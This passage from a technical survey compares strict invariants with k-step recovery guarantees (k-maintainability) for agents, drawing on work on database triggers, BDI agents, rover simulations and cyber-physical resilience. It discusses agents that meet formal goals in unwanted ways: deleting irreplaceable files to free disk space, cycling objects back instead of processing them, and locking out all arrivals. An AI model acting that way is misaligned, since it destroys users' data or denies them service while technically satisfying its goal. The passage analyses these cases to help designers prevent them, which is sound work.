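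In the example, a traditional system might refuse to delete Ana's record. The deletion would then no longer be an exogenous action, and a strict invariant would become achievable. However, Ana's record would stay in the database even if she had left the company. The trigger allows the deletion but also removes the record of Ben, who may still work there.

Nakamura and Baral, in *Invariance, maintenance and other declarative objectives of triggers*, treat invariance and maintenance as separate aims. They want designers to specify what a database's triggers should achieve, as a standard for judging the triggers. They propose four classes of constraints for these specifications and three types of triggers, and use an example from the literature to show which triggers suit which constraints.

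Such a specification is useful because a repair can restore consistency and still be a bad one. A trigger that emptied both tables after every deletion would also maintain the two rules, since empty tables satisfy them. So would a trigger that made Ben the new manager of Sales and deleted a department only if nobody was left in it. The company would probably prefer this last trigger, which also needs at most one step per department.

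### Goals that an agent monitors

A trigger only reacts to updates, but a robot usually has other goals, so it has to decide when a condition needs attention. Programmers often build such agents in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. A BDI program explicitly records the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has started, and it selects those plans from a library.

In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) write an entry in the agent's plan library as φ[α]ψ, meaning that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. For example, walking may be a reasonable way to get somewhere when the agent believes the distance is short. This requirement is weaker than the one k-maintainability places on a policy, because the library's format doesn't ensure that a plan works whenever φ is true.

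Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, describe how a BDI agent handles a maintenance goal, based on work by Duff, Harland and Thangarajah. Once the agent activates the goal, it monitors the condition and responds to what it believes:

| What the agent believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The condition holds and will continue to hold | keeps monitoring |
| The condition is false | adopts a recovery goal, to make it true again |
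| The condition holds but will become false unless the agent acts | adopts a preventive goal, to keep it true |

When the agent has restored the condition or removed the threat, it goes back to monitoring. If an attempt fails, it tries again. The maintenance goal ends when a success or failure condition becomes true, and the agent may also give up if it believes it cannot restore the maintained condition.

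This cycle provides no k-step guarantee, because it does not limit how long a recovery may take and it allows the agent to suspend the goal. While the goal is suspended, the agent neither monitors nor repairs the condition. The closure of such a program would have to include the states in which the goal is suspended. If the condition can be false in one of those states and the agent does not resume the goal, the program fails the definition for every k.

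The agent also acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong or out of date. This matters especially when one agent maintains a condition for another. In an example from Telang and colleagues, an aircraft operator pays an engine manufacturer to keep an engine in service. The manufacturer starts a repair only when it believes something is wrong or soon will be. If only the operator has noticed a fault, the operator has to report it first. A k-step guarantee for the engine would have to count the steps that pass before the manufacturer learns of the fault.

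### Before or after the failure

An agent with a reactive maintenance goal acts once the condition has failed, and one with a proactive goal acts when it foresees a failure. A designer might need a proactive goal for a rover that has to keep its battery above zero, because a reactive rover would start to look for a charger only when it could no longer move, which is a dead end in the sense used earlier.

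The designer can still use a reactive goal by choosing a more cautious condition. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, suggest a minimum charge, such as 20%, that is always enough for the rover to get back to a charger. The rover can then fall below the minimum without being stranded. They recommend proactive goals when the agent can reliably predict a violation from its other plans, and reactive goals with a cautious condition when it cannot.

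An agent can also look ahead when choosing which plans to adopt. White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017), in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*, describe a proposal by Hindriks and van Riemsdijk in which the agent predicts the effects of its plans and rejects those that would violate a maintenance goal. If this leaves no plan for some other goal, the agent relaxes that other goal. For example, a rover that cannot reach a distant rock and return might settle for a closer one.

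Looking ahead protects a condition against the agent's own actions. For example, a rover that uses no power when idle can empty its battery only by pursuing its other goals. Looking ahead cannot protect a condition against an exogenous action that may occur at any moment, such as a message arriving in the inbox. It helps with outside events only if they give some warning, as when rain slowly floods a road.

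### The Mars rover experiment

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of goal on a simulated Mars rover, in a scenario that Duff and colleagues had introduced. The rover moves on a 20-by-20 grid and has to visit between 1 and 15 randomly chosen places. Each move uses one unit of power. The battery holds 40 units, and the rover can recharge at a depot in the centre.

The reactive condition required the battery to hold more than 20 units. The farthest corner is 20 moves from the depot, so a rover that turns back at 20 units can always reach the depot. The proactive condition required the battery to hold more units than the rover needs to return from its current cell.

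Suppose the first place is six cells east and six north of the depot, and the second is ten cells south of the first. The rover reaches the first place with 28 units left. Eight moves later, it has 20 units left and is two cells short of the second place. In the simple reactive version, it has to go straight to the depot, eight moves away, before setting out again, and it reaches the second place after 38 moves in total. In the proactive version, it keeps going and arrives after 22 moves, with 18 units left for the ten-move trip back to the depot.

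Wu and colleagues compared four programs. Two used the original reactive and proactive methods of Duff and colleagues. The other two, one reactive and one proactive, used a new scheduler, which simulates many possible orders of actions before each decision and can combine steps that serve several goals. All four programs visited every place, so they were compared on power use. Over 100 runs, the original reactive program used the most power, followed by the original proactive program, the reactive program with the new scheduler, and the proactive program with the new scheduler.

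The experiment does not isolate the benefit of foresight, because the two kinds of goal also used different conditions. In the example above, a reactive rover that compared its charge with its distance from the depot would also have continued to the second place. The experiment does not test recovery from outside events either, since only the rover's own moves drain the battery.

### When a failure does lasting damage

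White and colleagues compared acting before a failure with acting after one. In their simulation, trucks deliver cargo while landslips block roads, rain floods them and some places become dangerous. Other vehicles can clear roads or make places safe. The agents try to ensure that each planned step will still work when its turn comes, rather than keeping a fixed condition true.

An agent estimates its confidence in each step from 0 to 1. A slippery road lowers this confidence even though a truck can still use the road. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the agent looks for a better plan before it reaches that step. An agent that has delegated a step to another agent whose truck is damaged can switch to an undamaged truck. White and colleagues compared these agents with agents that replanned only after a step failed, and with agents that did not try to recover.

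A failed step could damage the vehicle, destroy the cargo, or spill the cargo and make the road toxic. White and colleagues varied the chance of each kind of damage from 20% to 80% and ran each system ten times, with 100 deliveries per run.

| | Repair before failure | New plan after failure | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries made, 20% chance of damage | about 95% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| Deliveries made, 80% chance of damage | about 95% | 26.6% | 8.6% |
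| Planning calls per delivery, 20% chance | 9.91 | 5.62 | |
| Planning calls per delivery, 80% chance | 11.03 | 19.51 | |

At 80%, the agents that waited for failures needed more planning per delivery, mainly because they made so few deliveries. Multiplying their calls per delivery by the number of deliveries gives roughly 500 calls per run, about half as many as for the agents that acted early. Early repair therefore took more planning at every level of risk, but it was worth it because it prevented damage that later planning often could not undo.

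A k-maintaining policy also avoids trouble in advance, as when it takes the long route in the six-state system. But k-CONTROL needs a complete list of possible events and treats rare events the same as common ones. The agents in the simulation respond to signs of growing risk, which allows them to accept small risks but gives no guarantee. White and colleagues expect that agents will always need a way to recover from failures, because some come without warning.

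### Checking programs with reactive goals

According to Yadav and Sardina, almost all BDI platforms in 2012 supported only reactive maintenance goals. Such goals suit a designer who wants to check a program before using it. Yadav and Sardina developed a logic for reasoning about what a group of agents can guarantee, given their goals and plan libraries, whatever the other agents do. They also gave algorithms that answer these questions for a finite model of the world.

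For ordinary goals, which an agent achieves once and then drops, the algorithm takes exponential time in the number of agents and goals, because it has to track which goals each agent has already achieved, and n goals allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. For reactive maintenance goals, it takes only polynomial time. A reactive maintenance goal is active whenever its condition is false, so the algorithm can tell from the current state which goals are active.

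The logic can also express that a condition always holds no matter which applicable plans an agent selects. If the model included the counter of undisturbed steps described earlier, the same algorithm could check a k-step guarantee for a whole BDI program instead of a single policy. A BDI program may allow several actions in the same state. The model is simpler than most real programs because every agent can see the complete state, all agents move at the same time, and each plan consists of one action.

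### Planning a repair during execution

The agents described so far rely on repair plans written in advance or look for trouble before it happens. *SmartPM* (Marrella, 2013) presents a system that works out a repair only after something has gone wrong. The system manages processes, which are sets of tasks that people or programs carry out in a specified order. Its main application is emergency response, where teams with mobile devices work in places that may change at any moment.

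In most process management systems, the designer writes an exception handler for each problem that might occur. Other systems let an expert change the process while it is running. Marrella argues that neither approach suits an emergency, because nobody can foresee every problem and people may die while the system waits for an expert.

SmartPM keeps two descriptions of the world. The expected reality is what should be true if every task has gone as planned, and the physical reality is what is actually true. Suppose a task should have brought a rescue worker to a damaged building, but a blocked road has left the worker elsewhere. SmartPM then proceeds as follows:

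1. It notices that the two descriptions differ.
2. It determines whether the difference would prevent the process from finishing correctly. If not, the process continues.
3. Otherwise, it gives a planning program the physical reality as the initial state, the expected reality as the goal and the available tasks as the possible actions.
4. If the planner finds a sequence of tasks that leads from one to the other, SmartPM carries it out and resumes the process.

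Here, the repair might be to send the worker along another road. The designer has to describe what each task requires and what it changes, but doesn't have to write a handler for blocked roads.

The expected reality corresponds to E, although it changes as the process advances. The main difference from k-maintainability is that k-CONTROL does all its planning before the system starts, whereas SmartPM plans only from the state that has occurred. Planning from that state saves a great deal of work if most possible problems never arise, but SmartPM may not detect that a problem has no repair until the problem occurs. Planning also adds to the repair time, so the pause between outside events has to be long enough to plan the repair and carry it out.

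SmartPM's basic method stops the main process while it plans and carries out a repair. Unlike a database that holds back users' updates, SmartPM can hold back only its own tasks, so a fire keeps spreading while the process is stopped. Marrella therefore also proposes a version based on continuous planning, which does not directly stop the main process's tasks while the planner looks for a repair.

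### Tests of language-model agents

Some tests of agents built on large language models cover parts of the same guarantee. ITBench and AIOpsLab inject a fault into a running service, which the agent must then restore. If no other fault occurs during the repair, the test follows a single undisturbed run from one damaged state. The longest repair observed is only a lower bound on k, because the closure may contain worse states, including ones left by the agent's own unfinished repairs. To explore more of the closure, testers would have to add faults during a repair.

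In the BioBlue benchmarks, an agent has to hold a quantity near a target over many steps. An agent can satisfy k-maintainability and still score poorly on closeness to the target, because frequent disturbances can keep pushing the quantity away. Estimating k from such a test would also require a record of when the disturbances occurred and how many steps the agent took to return the quantity to the target after each.

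## What a recovery guarantee permits that a strict invariant forbids

A strict invariant forbids every violation, so it needs no rules about who causes one, how long it lasts or what harm it does. k-maintainability allows violations and limits only how many undisturbed steps the agent may take to end one. An agent can meet this limit and still behave in ways its designer would not accept.

### Violations that the agent causes

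In the two-buffer system, Baral and colleagues' policy 6-maintains an empty buffer 1. Suppose an agent follows this policy whenever buffer 1 holds an object. When buffer 1 is empty and buffer 2 is not, however, it moves an object back. After a single arrival, even if nothing else ever arrives, the system can repeat this cycle forever:

(0, 1) → M21 → (1, 0) → M12 → (0, 1)

The agent never processes the object, and buffer 1 is occupied half the time. The policy still 6-maintains the goal, because the agent moves objects back only from states in E and behaves as before in all other states. In general, an undisturbed agent needs to visit E only once in any k + 1 consecutive states.

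k-CONTROL does not produce such policies, because it assigns actions only to states outside E. But an agent may have useful work to do in E, such as processing the objects in buffer 2. The designer can safely add an action in a state of E if all its possible results are usable states that are also in E. In (0, 1), Proc passes this test and M21 fails it.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a similar rule for agents that might do harm while carrying out an order. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. They define two kinds of constraint on a condition C:

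- **dont-disturb(C):** the agent must never make C false. If it cannot carry out an order in any other way, it refuses the order.
- **restore(C):** the agent may make C false while it works. If C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the order itself requires otherwise or the agent finds no way to restore it.

For the files, C might be "this file still exists or is on a backup tape". An agent with this dont-disturb constraint could still free up space by copying a file to tape and then deleting it. A restore constraint suits less important requirements, such as compressing files again after searching them.

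Neither constraint requires the agent to correct a violation it did not cause. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the agent starts work, the agent may leave it that way. As a result, dont-disturb constraints never conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. They also cannot tell a diligent agent from an idle one, which k-maintainability can:

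| What the agent does | 6-maintains an empty buffer 1 | Never puts an object into buffer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes |
| Moves objects to buffer 2 and processes them | yes | yes |
| Also moves objects back | yes | no |

Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent causes change, and their formal definition depends on this. If C is true at the start, it must also be true after each of the agent's actions. Suppose C is the condition that buffer 1 is empty. The buffer starts empty, two objects arrive, and the agent moves one away. Buffer 1 still holds an object after this action, so by the definition the agent has broken the constraint, even though it only helped.

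When outside events can occur, we have to compare the states just before and just after each action. This version is also slightly stricter than the original definition, under which the agent may make C true and then false again if C is false at the start.

### Harm before the repair is complete

k-maintainability does not limit the total time outside E, since events can keep interrupting a repair. Even an undisturbed repair may do more harm than necessary. Suppose both buffers are full. One agent processes three objects and then moves three, while another alternates between processing and moving. Both empty buffer 1 in six steps, but the number of objects waiting there falls at different rates:

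| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each waiting object adds a penalty of one unit per step, the total penalty is 15 units for the first repair and 12 for the second. Both repairs have the same k.

Such differences may not matter much for an inbox, because a late answer is usually still useful. They matter more for a medical pump that sometimes delivers too much of a drug. Suppose an agent can always bring the patient's drug level back into the safe range within three hours if the pump does not fail again. If the model records only the drug level and each step takes an hour, the agent 3-maintains a safe level, even though the patient may die during those three hours.

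The designer can correct this by adding the harm to the state. Suppose the patient dies after ten hours at an unsafe level. If the pump can fail at any time, repeated failures can keep the level unsafe for ten hours under any policy. No action can restore the goal after the patient dies, so no policy k-maintains it for any k. The designer has to find a safer pump or justify assuming a limit on how often it fails.

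### Dead ends

k-maintainability does protect against one kind of lasting harm, because it rules out any policy that may lead to a state from which the agent cannot recover. In the six-state system, this is why the agent has to take the long route to h instead of the shortcut that passes one event away from the dead end g. The invariant "always h" cannot express this preference. The system starts in b, so both routes violate the invariant from the beginning. A strict invariant excludes dead ends outside E only by excluding every other state outside E as well.

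However, a dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach E, so k-maintainability permits irreversible damage to anything that E does not cover. Suppose the agent in the two-buffer system could also destroy everything in buffer 1 in one step. It would 1-maintain an empty buffer 1, and a search for the smallest k would favor this policy. The software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files succeeds in the same way. To prevent this, the designer has to record such losses in the state and exclude any state where they have occurred.

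The protection is also all or nothing. A policy with a tiny chance of reaching a dead end fails just like one that goes straight there. If every policy carries some risk of a dead end, the designer needs another way to compare them.

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, analyses such risks for AI systems that pursue a goal and can change files, databases or other parts of their environment. Wang defines goal loss as a step from a state where the goal is still reachable to one where it is not. Let πₜ be the probability that step t causes goal loss, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the goal is still reachable after H steps is then

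(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_H)

If the risk is a constant 0.1% per step, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Wang proves that the goal has a positive chance of surviving forever only if πₜ, the risk at step t, is always below 1 and the sum of all the πₜ is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 10% and halves at each step, the goal has about an 81% chance of surviving forever.

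A small constant risk is not good enough for a condition that an agent has to maintain indefinitely. A k-maintaining policy has no such risk if the model includes everything that can happen.

Repeated attempts also add to the risk. Suppose a task has ten stages, and each attempt at a stage has a 1% chance of losing the goal. If half of all attempts succeed and the agent can retry after any failure that doesn't lose the goal, Wang's formula gives a (50/51)¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of completing the task. If only a tenth of attempts succeed, the chance falls to (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, because the agent needs more attempts. If every route to the goal includes m steps that each have at least a probability p of losing it, no strategy can succeed with a probability above (1 − p)ᵐ, however many attempts it makes.

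Wang assumes that each action has a fixed effect and that nothing else changes the environment, so the risk comes only from the system's choice of actions. Wang's results also provide no warning signal, because the system may be unable to tell during a run whether its goal is still reachable.

### Locking out the source of the disturbance

Suppose the agent in the two-buffer system gains an action, Lock, that stops further arrivals. If it locks buffer 1 at its first opportunity, it 4-maintains an empty buffer 1. In the worst case, three objects arrive before its first step, and it then needs one step to lock the buffer and three to move the objects.

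No policy can do this in three steps. The agent would have to make the three moves without locking, which would leave buffer 2 full and buffer 1 open. Three more arrivals would then fill both buffers, and emptying buffer 1 would take at least six steps.

Without Lock, the smallest k is 6. A designer who looks only for the smallest k will therefore get an agent that refuses all further objects. A smaller k means a quicker return to E, but k-maintainability does not require the outside events to remain possible.

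A strict invariant can favor locking even more strongly. Suppose the agent and the environment strictly alternate turns, and the agent moves first. The agent can keep buffer 1 always empty only by locking it immediately, since otherwise an object may arrive on the environment's first turn. The invariant rules out every agent that leaves the buffer open, whereas the recovery goal allows some of them.

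Whether locking is acceptable depends on what it blocks and for how long. Database users generally accept a short delay while triggers restore consistency. But an agent that permanently closes a customer service inbox no longer provides customer service, and a robot that keeps a room clean by locking everyone out prevents people from using the room.

Weld and Etzioni suggested extending their constraints to name the people or agents whose actions each constraint covers. If a constraint named "everyone", an agent would clean up after all other agents and try to prevent all violations, including those by people.

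They saw several difficulties with this idea, which they called vigilance. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo changes they want or tidy up while they are still working. Users would probably find this extremely annoying. If the agent could not observe everything, it might also refuse useful work and spend all its time watching for dangers.

Leaving Lock out of the agent's actions prevents unwanted locking. Another way is to add an Unlock action and count a state as a success only if buffer 1 is both empty and open. The smallest k is then 6 again, because the earlier argument for the two buffers still applies and locking and unlocking would only add steps.

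If the designer accepts k = 8, the agent can lock buffer 1 during each repair and reopen it afterwards. Arrivals then cannot interrupt a repair, so the system keeps returning to an empty, open buffer however often objects arrive. This makes the goal stabilizable, but no objects can arrive during the short periods when the buffer is locked.

### The case for each requirement

If outside events alone can break a strict invariant, every policy fails it, so the invariant can't help a designer choose between policies. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about self-driving cars in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*. A car is supposed to stay in its lane at all times, but it may have to leave when another vehicle crowds it. They argue that the car should return promptly and then stay in the lane for as long as possible.

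A recovery goal also permits avoidable violations. A car that drifts out of its lane on an empty road and returns within k steps would satisfy the goal. If only the agent can break a condition, a strict invariant could provide protection that a recovery goal doesn't. According to Baral and colleagues, Ortiz uses "maintenance" in this stricter sense, in which the condition has to stay true throughout. A strict invariant suits a rule against deleting files that have no backup, as long as only the agent can delete them.

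We can also use a strict requirement to rank controllers if disturbances differ in size. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) measure the largest disturbance under which a system still meets a requirement over a finite period.

Suppose a room has to stay within one degree of its target temperature. One heating controller halves any deviation at each step, while another reduces it by only a fifth. If each step can add a disturbance of up to ε degrees, the deviation can approach 2ε under the first controller and 5ε under the second. Over a long period, the first can withstand disturbances of about 0.5 degrees, and the second about 0.2. If disturbances can reach 0.6 degrees, both controllers fail the strict requirement, but the first is still better because its deviation can approach only 1.2 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for the second.

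Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, design controllers that make this limit as large as possible. The approach needs disturbances whose size can vary, so it does not directly apply to a message arriving in an inbox.

### Forbidding some states and restoring others

A designer can also combine the two requirements by forbidding only the worst violations and requiring recovery from the rest. If F is the set of states the system must never enter, the designer wants a policy that k-maintains E and whose closure contains no state in F. This resembles masking tolerance, with F as the set of states that violate safety.

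In k-CONTROL, as mentioned earlier, the designer can do this by starting the counters of forbidden states at k. The reversed Horn clauses need one more group, which marks every forbidden state as unusable:

| Group | Clause | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | s̄ₖ | every state in F |

Under the clauses, a forbidden state now counts as having no path to E, even if the agent could easily recover from it. Group 2 rules out states from which an event can lead into F, and group 3 rules out actions that lead into F. If a state is in both E and F, group 0 gives s̄₀, so the state does not count as a success.

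The new clauses are also Horn, so the same algorithm solves them in linear time. If they have a model, the resulting policy never leaves the usable states, so it never enters F. Conversely, if some policy meets both requirements, its closure gives a model in which every state of F is unusable.

Suppose buffer 2 overheats when it holds three objects. E again contains the states in which buffer 1 is empty, and F contains (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Baral and colleagues' policy no longer qualifies, because it can fill buffer 2. For k = 6, the clauses leave twelve usable states, with these levels:

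| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **i = 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **i = 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **i = 3** | 4 | 5 | 6 |

From (1, 2), the agent used to need one step, but now it has to process an object before moving another. Some other repairs also take longer, but the worst case is still six steps, so the designer can rule out overheating without accepting a larger k.

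Two requirements may each be achievable alone but not together. Suppose F instead contains every state in which buffer 2 holds an object. An agent that does nothing keeps buffer 2 empty, and other agents 6-maintain an empty buffer 1. But no agent can do both, as the clauses show for any k of at least 1:

1. By group 6, (0, 1) is unusable.
2. In (1, 0), the agent's only action leads to (0, 1), so group 3 makes (1, 0) unusable.
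3. An arrival leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so group 2 makes (0, 0) unusable.
4. The system starts in (0, 0), which gives a contradiction.

Nor can a designer forbid a state that events alone can reach from the start, such as one in which buffer 1 is full.

Wooldridge and Dunne also combine tasks that require an agent to reach some states with tasks that require it to avoid others. Baral and colleagues say this framework allows policies that depend on the whole history but does not represent exogenous actions separately. A window of k undisturbed steps is therefore not straightforward to express in it.

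### Limits on the cost of a violation

Forbidden states separate acceptable violations from unacceptable ones but treat all the acceptable ones alike. Schwind, Okimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Systems Resilience*, instead give each state of affairs a cost and define four properties of a system's history:

- **l-resistance:** the cost never exceeds l.
- **⟨p, q⟩-recoverability:** whenever the cost rises above p, the total excess over p is at most q by the time the cost has come back down.
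- **f-functionality:** the average cost over a given period is at most f.
- **s-stabilizability:** no single change costs more than s. This is unrelated to stabilizability in the sense used so far.

A cost up to p is safe, a cost between p and l is tolerable for a while, and a cost above l is unacceptable. In one example, a disaster strikes two islands of a three-island country, and the costs at successive steps are 7, 5 and 3. If p is 3, the total excess over p is 4 + 2 = 6, so the country is ⟨3, 6⟩-recoverable. If a second disaster keeps the cost at 5 for one more step, the excess is 8, and the country is no longer ⟨3, 6⟩-recoverable. The printed formula adds up the full costs instead of the excess, which would give 12 in the first case, but the examples make it clear that the excess is intended.

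This measure can distinguish policies that have the same k. In the two-buffer system, let the cost be the number of objects in buffer 1, and let p be 2. Under Baral and colleagues' policy, buffer 1 is never full for more than two states in a row, so the system is ⟨2, 2⟩-recoverable. An agent that makes room in buffer 2 for all the objects before it starts moving them may leave buffer 1 full for four states, which makes the system ⟨2, 4⟩-recoverable. These limits hold however often objects arrive, because none can arrive while buffer 1 is full. If p is 0, no policy can guarantee a finite q, because arrivals can keep buffer 1 from ever becoming empty.

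As with forbidden states, a system may be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. Schwind and colleagues therefore call a system resilient only if a single strategy satisfies all four properties.

Their model treats outside events as uncertain results of the agent's moves. In *Resilience of Event-Driven Dynamic Systems*, Schwind, Magnin and Inoue (2013) instead represent events separately from the agent's actions and consider every order in which the events might occur. A strategy places the agent's actions between the events. It must make the same choice in any two histories that have been identical so far, because the agent cannot know which event will come next.

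### How long a recovery lasts

Chen and colleagues measure how long the condition holds after a recovery as well as how long the recovery takes. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to temporal operators and can describe numerical signals such as a car's position. Their requirement for a condition φ is

¬φ **U**[0, α] **G**[0, β) φ

Here **U** means "until" and **G** means "always", each within the time range that follows it. If φ is false, it must become true within time α (recoverability) and then stay true for at least time β (durability).

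The formula of Chen and colleagues applies to the first recovery, whereas a simpler requirement would ask only that φ stay true for some period of length β starting within time α. Suppose α is 5 and β is 4, and φ is false at steps 0 and 1, true at step 2, false at step 3 and true from step 4 on. This history satisfies the simpler requirement because a long enough period starts at step 4, but it violates the formula because the first recovery lasts only one step.

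Chen and colleagues also give each history a two-part score for how much earlier than α the recovery came and how much longer than β it lasted. The history above scores (3, −3). A score of (1, 1) is better than (−2, 3) because only the first meets both limits. Neither (2, 5) nor (3, 3) is better than the other, so if a requirement can be met in either way, they keep both scores instead of deciding which part matters more.

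Requiring the condition to last at least two steps would rule out the agent that keeps moving an object back into buffer 1. But it could also rule out a diligent agent when objects arrive often, because the formula does not distinguish recoveries ended by the agent from those ended by outside events. A designer could avoid this by requiring the condition to last only until the next outside event. An agent that never leaves E by its own actions would then always pass.

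*An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a controller designed to maximize the two measures. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) uses the same measures to describe the resilience of wireless networks. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) requires a system to return to a lower-risk situation within a fixed number of clock ticks. Its states therefore have degrees of safety, whereas k-maintainability distinguishes only between states inside E and states outside it.

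Even a quick and lasting recovery may take too much energy or control effort. Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the maximum additional energy a system may need to meet its requirements under disturbances, and test their method on models of a fighter jet and a mobile robot. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, study how strong a controller's inputs must be to meet a requirement despite disturbances, and the trade-off between keeping those inputs small and withstanding larger disturbances.
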